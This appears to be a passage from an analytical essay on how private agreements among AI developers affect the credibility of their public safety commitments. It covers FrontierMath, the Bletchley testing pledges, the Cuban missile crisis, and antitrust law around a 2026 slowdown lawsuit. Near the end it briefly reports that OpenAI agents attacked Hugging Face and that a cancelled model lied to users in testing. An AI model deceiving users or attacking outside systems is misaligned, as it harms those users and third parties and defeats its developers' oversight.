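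The holdout set was less ready than the apology implied. Besiroglu described it as unseen by OpenAI and as a means of independent verification, but Epoch later wrote that it was still finalising the set and that OpenAI would receive the problems, though not the solutions.

A set of 50 problems is also rather small for checking a model's score. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a standard error of about 6 percentage points (the square root of 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50), so any score between roughly 13% and 37% would be unsurprising. If a model scored 25% on the problems OpenAI had seen, the holdout could therefore reveal a true success rate closer to 5%, but it would be unlikely to reveal one of 20%.

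A sentence in the November announcement saying that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers would have prevented the dispute about sponsorship. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to publish the same information without waiting for complaints. Disclosure would not have settled what OpenAI could do with the problems. The parties needed a written clause that defined "training" and covered repeated testing during development.

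### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

The terms in the FrontierMath case became public late. After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, people could not even establish whether any terms existed beyond the published ones.

*Ground zero for AI safety* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a private meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A few weeks later, Sunak announced that the three companies would give British researchers early access to their models. Over the following year, the government and others described this promise in several ways.

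| Date of the promise | Who described it | Companies | What they had promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Sunak, as reported by Morrison, in *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Early access to new models for safety research |
| Before the summit | Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Pre-release access to their latest models for evaluation |
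| 2 November 2023 | UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the session | Ten names, with Google and Google DeepMind listed separately | They "recognised the importance" of bringing governments and developers together |
| 2 November 2023 | The chair's summary, from the UK government | "the companies developing frontier AI" | State-led testing of the next generation of models before release |

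The last two rows describe the same day and come from the same government, but agreeing to testing before release is a substantial promise, while recognising the importance of something is not a promise at all. Sunak used the stronger version in the UK government's press release *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, where he called the outcome a "historic agreement" to test models before and after release. The company quotations in the same press release are more careful. Hassabis was excited to see the new AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, and Amodei looked forward to "partnering closely" with it, but neither said that his company would hand over a model before releasing it.

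UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

The dispute began in April 2024, when Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute access before a release. Computer Weekly's count, in which three of four developers had not complied, refers to the same episode. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Neither said that his company had never agreed to the tests, which would have been the obvious reply if it had given no assurance.

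UK AISI gave a more favourable account. It wrote in 2024 that it had tested one frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from leading companies "following the testing agreement at Bletchley". So the body that was supposed to receive the models believed there had been an agreement. UK AISI later reported conducting several pre-deployment tests. Some delay is normal for a new testing body, and a company that had shared nothing by April 2024 may have shared a model afterwards.

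Most likely, the companies gave officials a real but loose assurance of access, and nobody settled which models it covered, how long before release the institute would receive them, or what its staff could do with them. Ministers may instead have heard polite general support and announced it as a deal. Sunak was hosting the summit and had an obvious reason to want a deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's account of a commitment secured beforehand supports the first explanation, while the weak wording of the session statement supports the second.

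The uncertainty lasted for years. In August 2025 the campaign group PauseAI UK released a letter in which 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges by launching Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without details of its safety testing. *TIME* confirmed that the company had not given the British institute access to the model before release (reposted as *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*). Google DeepMind had reportedly complied in 2024. Whether it had now broken the Bletchley promise depended on whether that promise covered every major model or only the next one, and no published text specifies which.

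A one-page schedule would have been enough if it had listed the companies, the models covered, the minimum number of days before release, the kind of access and any exceptions. The companies could also have corrected Sunak in November 2023 if he had overstated what they had promised. That would have embarrassed their host, but by staying silent they got credit for a promise that some of them were not ready to keep.

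### What Anthropic is said to have promised

The dispute about Anthropic is the least documented. In a March 2023 essay on its core views about safety, the company wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities and that it had held back the first version of Claude in 2022. Readers could take these statements as a policy or as an account of one decision.

A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented it as stronger than its competitors' models, and critics accused the company of breaking its word. They said Anthropic's leaders had privately assured people that the company would stay close to the frontier, because its safety research required capable models, but would not push the frontier forward. The opposing account is that the leaders had described an inclination that might change with circumstances, and that Anthropic had never made such a commitment.

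The evidence for an assurance is mostly people's recollections of conversations, some of them second-hand. No letter, recording or contract containing one has come to light. The 2023 essay makes it plausible that Anthropic's leaders said something of the sort in private, since they were saying something similar in public, but it does not show that the remark was a promise. Anthropic's formal safety policy, first published in September 2023, tied further development to safeguards and did not include a promise to stay behind competitors.

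Even a perfect transcript might not settle whether Anthropic broke its commitment, because "advance the frontier" has several meanings. If the best model on the market scores 80 on some test, a rival has an unreleased model scoring 85, and Anthropic releases one scoring 82, then Anthropic has improved on what the public can buy, but the rival has already built something better. If the rival then releases its model early in response, Anthropic has also sped up the race, which may be what the listeners cared about most.

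Anthropic could have avoided much of this by adding a sentence to the essay about whether, and on what conditions, it would release a model better than any other on the market. Saying plainly that it accepted no such limit would also have worked. People deciding whether to fund the company or work for it would then have relied on the same words as everyone else.

### Two arrangements that the companies disclosed

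The text of the Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 information-sharing agreement between developers, for example, is not public, but this has caused no comparable dispute so far because the Forum made only modest claims about it. Nobody outside the Forum has relied on a member to share a particular vulnerability by a particular date. A dispute could arise if a member withheld a vulnerability and an attacker exploited it.

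In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and they published their findings on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy.

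This arrangement was private while the work was going on, but the secrecy did little harm. The companies announced the tests after finishing them, so the public could examine the results instead of trusting a promise. A private term could still have affected which results were published. If either company had held a veto, only findings that both could tolerate would have appeared. Some published results were unflattering, which makes a strict veto less likely but does not rule out milder editing.

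Pacing is harder to disclose in this way. Two developers could announce a slowdown after completing it, but competitors, investors and governments would want to know about it while it was happening.

### What caused each failure

The table separates three causes that critics tend to run together.

| Case | Secrecy | Vague or oral terms | Changed plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI contract | Main cause | Some: the profit test needed a forecast | Yes: new terms in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
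| FrontierMath | Main cause of the sponsorship dispute | Main cause of the training dispute | None known |
| Bletchley testing | Possible, if fuller terms existed | Main cause | Possible |
| Anthropic and the frontier | Possible, if there was an assurance | Main cause | Possible |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Text unpublished, but no known dispute | Voluntary by its own description | None known |
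| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Only until the results came out | Little left to interpret | None known |

If the parties had published every document they had on the day of the public statement, the argument over the meaning of AGI and the complaint that OpenAI had secretly sponsored FrontierMath would largely have disappeared. The argument over training on the FrontierMath problems would have survived, because that promise was oral. In the Bletchley and Anthropic cases, there may have been nothing more to publish. A rule requiring companies to disclose their written agreements would therefore have dealt with about half of the trouble, and the rest would have required someone to write the terms down first.

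A change of plans is the hardest cause to identify from outside. Microsoft and OpenAI were entitled to amend their contract, and the later amendments left a public record. An informal assurance leaves no record when the speaker changes his mind. If Anthropic's leaders sincerely meant to stay behind the frontier in 2022 but had decided otherwise by 2024, the people they had told would feel deceived, even though nobody had lied to them. A dated written commitment would at least show which version applied at what time.

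These cases are also a biased sample, because terms that stayed secret are missing. Each dispute became public through chance circumstances. OpenAI had to give its investors documents, and a lawsuit put the 2019 contract into evidence. FrontierMath depended on dozens of mathematicians, and a colleague of theirs complained. The failure of the Bletchley promise was visible because model release dates are public.

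A rough calculation suggests how strong the bias could be. If each person who knows a secret has a 2% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others, a secret known to 100 people has a 98% chance of coming out within two years (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰), and one known to five people has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). The 2% figure is invented, but the gap would remain large under most plausible assumptions. The record also omits private terms that caused no quarrel, so it cannot establish how often such terms do harm. It is least informative about unwritten understandings between two chief executives, which few people would know about and no document would record.

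## How a prior private agreement changes what a public commitment proves

If a private agreement between two chief executives comes to light after their companies have made public promises, people who relied on those promises have to decide how far to revise their view. The agreement can weaken the promises as evidence in four ways. Announcements that looked like separate decisions may reflect a single joint decision. A secret exit condition may make a permitted exception look like a breach, or give a real breach an excuse. Privately agreed definitions may narrow what was promised. And the promises may cover only what the companies had already planned. But an agreement can also make a slowdown more likely, because no company has to fear being the only one to slow down.

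### Four announcements and one decision

In a hypothetical example, an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the leading developers will slow down next year. Four of them then announce that they intend to. She judges that a company is twice as likely to announce this if a slowdown is coming as it is if one isn't, so each announcement doubles the odds (the chance of a slowdown divided by the chance of no slowdown). A probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. Four doublings raise the odds to 4, which is a probability of 80%.

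The calculation works only if the companies decided separately. If they decided together and then each published a statement, the four statements report one decision. Giving that decision the weight of a single announcement raises the odds only to 0.5, a probability of 33%. The other three statements show little more than that the companies kept to their publication plan.

| What the observer assumes | Odds of a slowdown | Probability |
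|---|---|---|
| Nobody has announced anything | 0.25 | 20% |
| Four independent announcements | 0.25 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 4 | 80% |
| One joint decision with the weight of one announcement | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Four announcements that partly follow one another | 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 ≈ 1 | 50% |
| An agreement that itself multiplies the odds by six | 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 | 60% |

Companies' endorsements can lose their independence without any private contact. Three of the four executives whose endorsements Berkowitz timed on 12 September 2026 were replying to a public essay, so even an observer certain that the executives had never spoken privately should have given the later replies less weight than the first. The fourth row of the table describes that day better than the second does.

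The last row shows the opposing effect. The observer learns that the companies have agreed to slow down, and she thinks the agreement multiplies the odds by six because it removes each company's fear of slowing down alone. This brings her estimate to 60%. The announcements don't raise it further, since the agreement required the companies to make them.

Discovering an agreement can therefore raise or lower an observer's estimate, depending on what she believed before. Someone who suspected a joint decision of little weight would go from 33% to 60%, while someone who had counted four separate decisions would drop from 80% to 60%. The second observer would stay at 80% only if the agreement multiplied the odds by 16 instead of six. Even a factor of six, which may be reasonable for a contract with penalties, is too high for many arrangements, such as an exchange of views over dinner.

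### A three-month delay with a secret way out

Suppose developers A and B announce on 1 March that neither will release a new model for three months. Their confidential contract adds that the delay ends early if a developer outside the agreement releases a stronger model. On 20 April, A releases its model. What this release proves depends on whether an outside developer had already released a stronger model, and on whether the observer knows the contract's terms.

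| Observer | An outside rival released a stronger model on 10 April | No outside rival has released one |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who has read only the announcement | A appears to have broken its promise | A appears to have broken its promise |
| B, the other party | A was free to release, and so is B | A has broken the contract, unless B excused it |
| An auditor who has read the terms | The contract allowed the release, if the rival's model counts as "stronger" | A has broken the contract, unless the parties changed it orally |

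The outsider concludes in both cases that A broke the contract, but in one of them the contract permitted the release. If A explains that competition forced it to release, he will probably take this for an excuse invented afterwards. Even when he is right, A can hint that confidential terms permitted the release, and he has no way to refute it. In either case, he can fairly complain that A misled the public, since the announcement mentioned no exception.

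B knows the terms and any later changes to them, but it cannot see A's internal schedule. If a launch takes six weeks to prepare, A must have begun work on this one in early March, weeks before the rival's release on 10 April. The contract may still have allowed the launch, but B would be right to doubt that A ever meant to wait. An auditor would need A's launch records, not just the contract, to find out when the work began. If the rival's model were better at programming but worse at biology, an auditor who had read only the contract would also struggle to judge whether its release allowed A to launch, unless the contract named a test.

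The exit condition also shortens the delay that the public can expect. If outside rivals release stronger models at random, on average one every four months, the chance that none appears within three months is about 47% (*e* to the power of −0.75). If A and B then release as soon as the contract lets them, the average delay is about 2.1 months, rather than the three months the public was told. Nobody can correct for this difference without knowing the clause.

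### Narrow definitions and costless promises

The public can see an early release, and the company has to explain it, but a narrow private definition may leave the company with nothing to explain. Suppose two developers publicly promise to use no more than 100 units of computing power to train any model, but privately agree to count only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. If one developer uses 90 units on pre-training and 60 more on reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model learns from rewards, it has kept the private agreement while using 150 units, 50% more than the public would think allowed. The Microsoft–OpenAI contract similarly gave the publicly used term "AGI" a private definition based on profit.

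An auditor can make this worse. If the auditor applies the private definition and reports only that the developer complied, the public will take the report as confirmation of the promise it read. The report would be accurate but misleading. A certificate of compliance should therefore at least quote the definitions the auditor used.

A complete and clearly worded promise can also change little. If A's model could not have been ready before 24 May, a promise to wait until 1 June delays its release by at most eight days. Private talks make such promises easier to arrange, because companies that compare schedules can pick a date that inconveniences neither. A promise's effect is the difference between what a company does and what it would have done without the promise. Outsiders cannot observe what it would have done, but a schedule written before the talks began would be good evidence.

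A promise to do what was already planned still has some value, because plans change, especially when a competitor does something unexpected. A company that has publicly promised to wait until June will find it harder to bring the launch forward to April if its engineers finish early.

### The case for negotiating in private

In 1918, President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", meaning that the public should see both the agreement and the negotiation. Many later theorists accept the first demand but question the second. The economics paper *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* distinguishes open-door bargaining, in which the people whom the negotiators represent watch the whole process, from closed-door bargaining, in which they see only the final outcome.

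*Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004) models negotiations in which people do not know whether their representative shares their interests. If they watch him negotiate, he has a reason to prove his loyalty by refusing to compromise, even when he thinks a compromise would serve them. Both sides do this, and talks that could have succeeded break down. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* similarly finds that negotiators who are bad at judging their opponents bargain more aggressively in public to look more skilled than they are.

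This could happen to AI companies. One chief executive might accept a delay of up to four months, while another wants at least two. In private, they could settle on three. But if the first has already said publicly to investors that he will accept no more than one month, and the second has told her staff that anything under six would be a sham, each would look weak or insincere by accepting three, so they may end up with no delay at all.

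Research on international organisations gives this argument some support. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of trade disputes at the World Trade Organization, notes evidence that states are more likely to settle when they negotiate in private.

Requiring negotiations to be public may not make them more open. *Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that as formal meetings become public, negotiators have reason to move sensitive business to informal settings, and it tests this with three decades of data on informal breaks in meetings of the Council of the European Union. A law that made developers publish the minutes of every meeting might therefore lead them to hold fewer meetings and make more phone calls, which would leave investigators with fewer records than if the law had let the companies keep confidential minutes.

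### The case against it

Privacy also has a drawback in Stasavage's model, because a negotiator whom nobody is watching can agree to something that suits him better than the people he represents. In the trade disputes, the losers often have no part in the negotiations. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* argues that private settlement lets two governments strike deals at the expense of other countries. Aidan Gomez made a similar complaint about the leading AI labs.

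Competition seems to make back-room deals more tempting. In *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman let participants in a laboratory experiment choose between public and private messages. When participants had to compete with one another, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever could propose a division. Without competition, they talked openly. Making all messages public in the competitive setting reduced competition and led to more equal outcomes. Laboratory stakes are small, but frontier developers certainly compete with one another.

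A public act can also be weaker evidence of what the actor believes if it was part of a private bargain. Malis and Smith (2021) model a foreign leader's visit to a government whose hold on power is uncertain. The government's domestic opponents can infer from the visit that the foreign power expects the government to last. But if the government offered a concession in return, the leader may have come for the concession, and the visit is weaker evidence of that expectation. Such exchanges become possible when opponents see the visit but not the negotiations, and in the model they always benefit the foreign power. Similarly, if a developer endorsed a rival's safety plan in return for cheap computing capacity, its endorsement would be poor evidence that it thought the plan was good.

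Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, gives another reason to prefer public promises. He assumes that a leader who takes a public stand and then backs down suffers politically at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. A leader who is bluffing has reason to avoid this, so an adversary can learn something from a public stand that it could not learn from a private message. In Fearon's model, audience costs rise as the confrontation goes on.

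In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways of gaining credibility. Tying hands creates a penalty for failing to follow through later, while sinking costs means paying now, for instance by mobilising troops. A developer ties its hands by publishing a date before which it will not release a model, and sinks costs by leaving expensive chips idle. The idle chips are persuasive even if the developer has a secret understanding with a rival, unless it planned to leave them idle anyway.

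If a company has a secret exit condition, the public will still be angry at an early release, so part of the audience cost remains until the company reveals the condition, which it can do when it most needs the excuse. With a private definition, the public may never notice that anything has gone wrong, in which case the company faces no audience cost.

Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are in practice. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimates that they work as a commitment device once a dispute has begun, but that countries with higher audience costs start disputes more freely. Snyder and Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) found hardly any evidence of the mechanism in crises since 1945. Leaders usually worded their threats so that they could retreat later, and the public cared more about the substance of a policy than about the leader's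 consistency. The paper found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

### How far the theory applies to companies

The posturing in Stasavage's model probably applies well to AI executives, since they also perform for people who cannot see their real views. The idea of a representative applies less well. A chief executive represents shareholders, while the people most exposed to a dangerous AI model may own no shares and have no vote on the board. Negotiating in private could therefore help even a chief executive who represents the company perfectly reach a deal that shareholders like and the public would not.

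Fearon's mechanism requires an audience that punishes broken promises. Voters can remove a leader, but customers who get a better model two months early may be pleased, and so may investors. Employees who joined a company because of its safety promises are more likely to punish it, as are officials who relied on those promises. If people mostly judge the outcome, as Snyder and Borghard's finding about substance and consistency suggests, a company that breaks its promise and releases a popular product may go unpunished. A contract that makes such a company pay its rival for a breach could restrain it more than its public promise does.

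In any of these settings, the closed-door argument supports keeping only the negotiations private, because its models compare watching the talks with seeing their outcome. Executives can stop posturing once the talks are private, without also keeping their definition of "training" secret.

Some promises really would be impossible if the outcome had to be public, however, and the best-known example comes from the Cold War.

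### The secret promise about the Jupiter missiles

In October 1962 the United States was trying to get Soviet nuclear missiles out of Cuba. On Saturday 27 October a letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Americans remove their Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey in return. President Kennedy replied with a formal letter that offered only a promise not to invade Cuba. He also sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to tell the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would remove the Jupiters too. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, has published several participants' accounts of the meeting side by side.

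Dobrynin's cable to Moscow that night reports that the withdrawal would take at least four to five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public, because an announcement would "damage the entire structure of NATO". McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later added that Robert Kennedy was to warn Dobrynin that any Soviet mention of the assurance would make it "null and void". This was an exit condition triggered by disclosure. The cable records the demand for secrecy but not this consequence, so the two governments may have had different ideas of what would end the deal.

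The Soviets then tried to get the promise in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin delivered an unsigned letter from Khrushchev that set out the understanding, and Robert Kennedy handed it back the next day. According to Dobrynin (1962), in *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin*, Kennedy confirmed the understanding but feared that such letters might surface one day and do "irreparable harm" to his political career. He offered his word instead, and said that Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the Soviet specialist Llewellyn Thompson also knew of the promise and would confirm it.

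Kennedy's own record of the same conversation, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for the Secretary of State from the Attorney General* (1962), is very different. In it he tells Dobrynin that there could never be a deal over the Turkish bases and that Khrushchev's letter was misleading. In his account of the first meeting, *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin*, Kennedy (1962) also wrote that there could be "no quid pro quo", and someone crossed out by hand the sentence that mentioned four or five months.

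An auditor who had only the American file would have concluded that no agreement existed, and other papers would have reinforced the mistake. In *Political and Military Considerations Bearing on Turkish and Italian IRBM's*, a memorandum to the president dated 9 November, Rusk (1962) advised against phasing out the missiles in the near future, although he had himself proposed the private assurance two weeks earlier. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, suggest that the memorandum would have placated officials who opposed the withdrawal and did not know about the deal. Internal documents are often the best evidence of an understanding between companies, but they can also be written to hide one.

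The Americans kept the promise. Burr and Nuti cite a note from Defense Secretary Robert McNamara showing that the last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, 179 days after the first meeting and a few weeks later than the upper end of Robert Kennedy's estimate. Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid to win over the reluctant Turkish military. It also removed the Jupiters from Italy, which the conversation with Dobrynin had not mentioned, because removing only those in Turkey would have made the deal conspicuous.

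The promise probably brought forward a withdrawal that would have come eventually, which is still a real concession. Rusk later wrote that the missiles "were coming out in any event", and the president had wanted them gone for some time. Khrushchev called the pledge symbolic because the missiles were obsolete. But wanting them gone at no set date is different from withdrawing them by April. Rusk's November memorandum, the objections of the outgoing American commander in Europe and the compensation given to Turkey all suggest that the missiles would have stayed longer without the deal.

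The public and most of the government were misled about the deal. Burr and Nuti count nine American officials who knew. Rusk and McNamara told Congress there had been no deal, and the president and McNamara denied it to the Italian prime minister. "We denied in every forum that there was any deal," Bundy recalled. Some denials were probably sincere. John McNaughton, the Pentagon lawyer who directed the removal of the missiles, later said that the removal had nothing to do with the settlement of the crisis. McNamara had told him not to ask why he was getting the job. A company spokesperson who denies an agreement may likewise not know that it exists.

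The deal gradually became less secret during the 1970s, but the American side did not admit it until January 1989. At a conference in Moscow that month, President Kennedy's former speechwriter Theodore Sorensen confessed that he had cut an explicit reference to it from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

The case strongly supports the argument for negotiating in private. With war perhaps a day away, privacy allowed the president to make a concession he thought he could not make in front of his allies. That reason is a much weaker defence of 26 years of denial. By the summer of 1963 the missiles had gone from both places, though disclosure would still have embarrassed the president in front of Turkey, Italy and American voters.

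The Cuban missile crisis also shows how a hidden concession can distort the lesson others draw from a public act. For years it looked as though Kennedy had made a public demand and Khrushchev had simply backed down. Snyder and Borghard argue that this only superficially resembles what Fearon's theory predicts, because Kennedy's threats were ambiguous and Khrushchev seems not to have noticed the American domestic pressures that were supposed to make them credible. Khrushchev also received a private promise about Turkey in return. Anyone who cited the crisis as proof that public commitments work, without knowing about that promise, was crediting the public threat with part of what the promise had achieved.

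The Americans probably kept that private promise because the Soviet government could find out whether the missiles had gone, could expose the deal if they had not, and would have further dealings with Washington. Audience costs can hardly explain it, since almost no audience knew of the promise. Two AI companies might also have future dealings and embarrassing secrets they could expose. But a training run is much harder for a rival to observe than a missile base, so the most useful of the three conditions, the ability to check, may be missing.

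### When a prior agreement makes a public commitment more credible

A prior agreement helps most when companies were holding back mainly because they feared moving alone. If a company would gain more by racing while its rivals waited, the agreement also needs a penalty and a way to detect breaches. The larger the penalty, the less likely detection has to be.

The terms of a private agreement matter as much as the motives behind it. An agreement adds credibility if it requires more than the companies had planned to do and if its definitions match the ordinary reading of the public text. Side terms stricter than the announcement also help, although outsiders cannot credit the companies for terms they have not seen. An exit condition need not count against a promise if the companies publish it. A promise to wait three months unless an outside rival releases a stronger model sounds weaker than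 an unconditional promise, but many people would find it easier to believe.

A prior private agreement makes a public commitment less credible when the companies present a joint decision as several independent ones, or when an undisclosed term lets a company withdraw if something happens that is likely to occur before the commitment expires. The commitment is also less credible if only the parties know how its key terms are defined, or if one of them privately received something in return for its public support.

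Conduct after the announcement can make up for some of this. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that a state can reassure others simply by keeping up a cooperative public story, because the story burdens a hostile state, which has to hide or give up policies that contradict it. Earlier theory had dismissed such stories as cheap talk. A developer that publicly claimed to be slowing down while secretly racing would have a similar problem, since it would have to keep its story consistent in front of hundreds of engineers, its suppliers and any on-site evaluators. The same pressure would do little to expose a private definition that only a few executives and lawyers had read.

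Different weaknesses call for different disclosures. An observer only needs to know that an agreement exists to avoid counting one decision four times, but must read the terms to find a hidden exit or a narrow definition. A promise that changes nothing is harder to detect, because the contract may look sound. Evidence that the promise changed nothing would be in the schedules each company drew up before the talks began.

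## How courts and regulators establish that an agreement exists

The documents that would show what developers privately agreed to are mostly in the companies' own files, but courts and regulators can force companies to hand them over. American competition law also has well-tested rules for deciding whether rivals made an agreement they deny, because cartels have been hiding agreements for more than a century.

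The main statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, whose Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has long read this as forbidding only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or to cut output merely to stifle competition, are illegal *per se*, which means that a court can find them unreasonable without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

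A plaintiff suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act must first prove an agreement. A developer that slows down on its own does not break Section 1, even if its customers suffer and a rival does the same a week later for its own reasons. The agreement can be unwritten, as long as the parties have committed themselves to a common plan. Talks alone are not an agreement, but they can be evidence of one.

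### From similar behaviour to an agreement

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road tend to charge the same price because each can read the other's sign. Courts therefore want more than parallel conduct before they infer an agreement.

The Supreme Court applied this principle to the start of a lawsuit in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet customers had sued the large regional companies created by the break-up of AT&T. Each company had resisted new competitors in its own territory and stayed out of the others' territories, and the customers alleged that the companies had agreed to do both. The Court held that a complaint must contain facts that, if true, make an agreement plausible and not just conceivable. This complaint failed because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolists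 might well stay out of each other's territories without an agreement. The Court was partly concerned that a weak complaint could force a company into a costly search through years of records.

*Twombly* also shows the risk of building a case from executives' remarks. The plaintiffs quoted the head of Qwest, a phone company, as saying that competing in a neighbour's territory might turn a quick dollar "but that doesn't make it right". The Court read the full newspaper coverage and noted that he had also called such competition economically unsustainable, which was a reason to stay out whatever the other companies did.

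To get past this stage, plaintiffs usually add "plus factors", facts that are more likely if the companies agreed than if they acted separately. Meetings between rivals are a weak plus factor because they show only an opportunity to agree. Conduct against a company's own interest is usually stronger. Suppose a developer expects to lose $200 million in sales if it alone delays a launch by three months, but only $20 million if its rivals delay too. A delay would be hard to explain unless the developer expected the others to wait or had its own reason to delay, such as its safety team finding that the model deceives users.

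In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court upheld a finding of conspiracy even though no witness testified that the competitors had discussed the plan with one another. In 1934 the manager of two dominant cinema chains in Texas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees. He demanded that they stop letting cheaper cinemas show their best films for less than 25 cents, or in double bills, after the films' first run. The distributors largely complied in several cities. Each knew that the others had received the same demand, and each risked losing business if it complied alone but could gain if they all did. The new terms were also a sharp break from past practice, and the distributors did not call as witnesses the executives who could have explained the decision. The Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by accepting an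 invitation to join a common plan, without any earlier agreement among themselves.

A recent price-fixing case shows how the two precedents work in practice. A&O Shearman's *District Court Denies Cardboard-Makers’ Motion To Dismiss In Price-Fixing Class Action* (2026) describes a complaint against twelve manufacturers of containerboard, which is used to make cardboard boxes. The plaintiffs alleged seven rounds of parallel increases that raised prices by about 30%, in a market where the defendants controlled at least 85% of sales and met through trade associations. The companies blamed the pandemic and higher costs. On 4 September 2026 the judge let the case continue, finding an agreement plausible for six of the seven rounds. She was particularly struck by the allegation that manufacturers had put the same increase of $50 a ton into effect on the same day, after two and a half years without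 an increase. She ruled only that the allegations deserve investigation, not that the companies had agreed.

After a complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs need evidence of an agreement. The best evidence is a document that records the agreement or testimony from a participant, but plaintiffs can also rely on circumstantial evidence if it tends to rule out independent action. To win a civil jury trial, they must persuade the jury that an agreement more likely than not existed.

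### The lawsuit of 18 September 2026

Six days after Amodei published his essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing models. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, is in the federal court for the Northern District of California and was brought on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, reports that the plaintiffs make a single claim under Section 1 and want triple damages and an injunction.

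According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies from Musk, Altman and Hassabis as acceptance. It relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes.

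Levine also describes an alleged private track: a July statement by senior staff at three of the companies, a working group that has met regularly since July, and Lehane's confirmation on 15 September that the companies had been working together for weeks. Only the working group was private. The July statement called for government support, as AP reports, and Lehane was speaking at a press briefing. For now, the working group is an allegation by the plaintiffs, who did not attend its meetings. If it exists as alleged, its records could show what the companies had settled before 12 September.

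*Interstate Circuit* is the obvious precedent for a case about a public invitation. As with the cinema manager's letter in that case, every recipient of the essay knew the others had read it. The July statement's reference to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" also supports the claim that each company needed the others to act with it.

The comparison is weaker on the terms and on what happened next. The cinema manager named a price, and distributors imposed it. Amodei's essay set no common release date or limit on computing power that the others could adopt that day. Altman committed OpenAI to embedded evaluators, which do not by themselves slow development, and Hassabis made no commitment for Google. Musk wrote three words of approval and soon predicted that research would not slow. A jury might still find that the four shared an understanding, but it would have to work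 out what they had agreed to do.

The defendants' arguments on the merits are not yet public. They are likely to argue that each executive gave an opinion and remained free to act. The companies can also point to reasons for slowing down that did not depend on a rival's promise. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months before Amodei's supposed offer. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the lawsuit began, but Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the model had been good at lying to users during testing.

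The companies may also argue that courts should judge common safety standards under the rule of reason, and that the law protects competitors who jointly petition the government. The second argument would cover a request for regulation or an exemption, but not a private agreement to slow down in the meantime. AP reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to a company deciding by itself to slow down.

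Another dispute is whether the companies' comments about antitrust law show that they had an agreement. Amodei wrote that some coordination might need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said two days later that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Stan reports that the plaintiffs cite this sequence as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. It is weak evidence of an agreement, because a careful executive would ask about the law before making one, and Amodei was describing a step he hoped companies would take later. AP quotes Altman as talking about starting "the work of providing this confidence" in safety, which need not mean limiting the pace of development.

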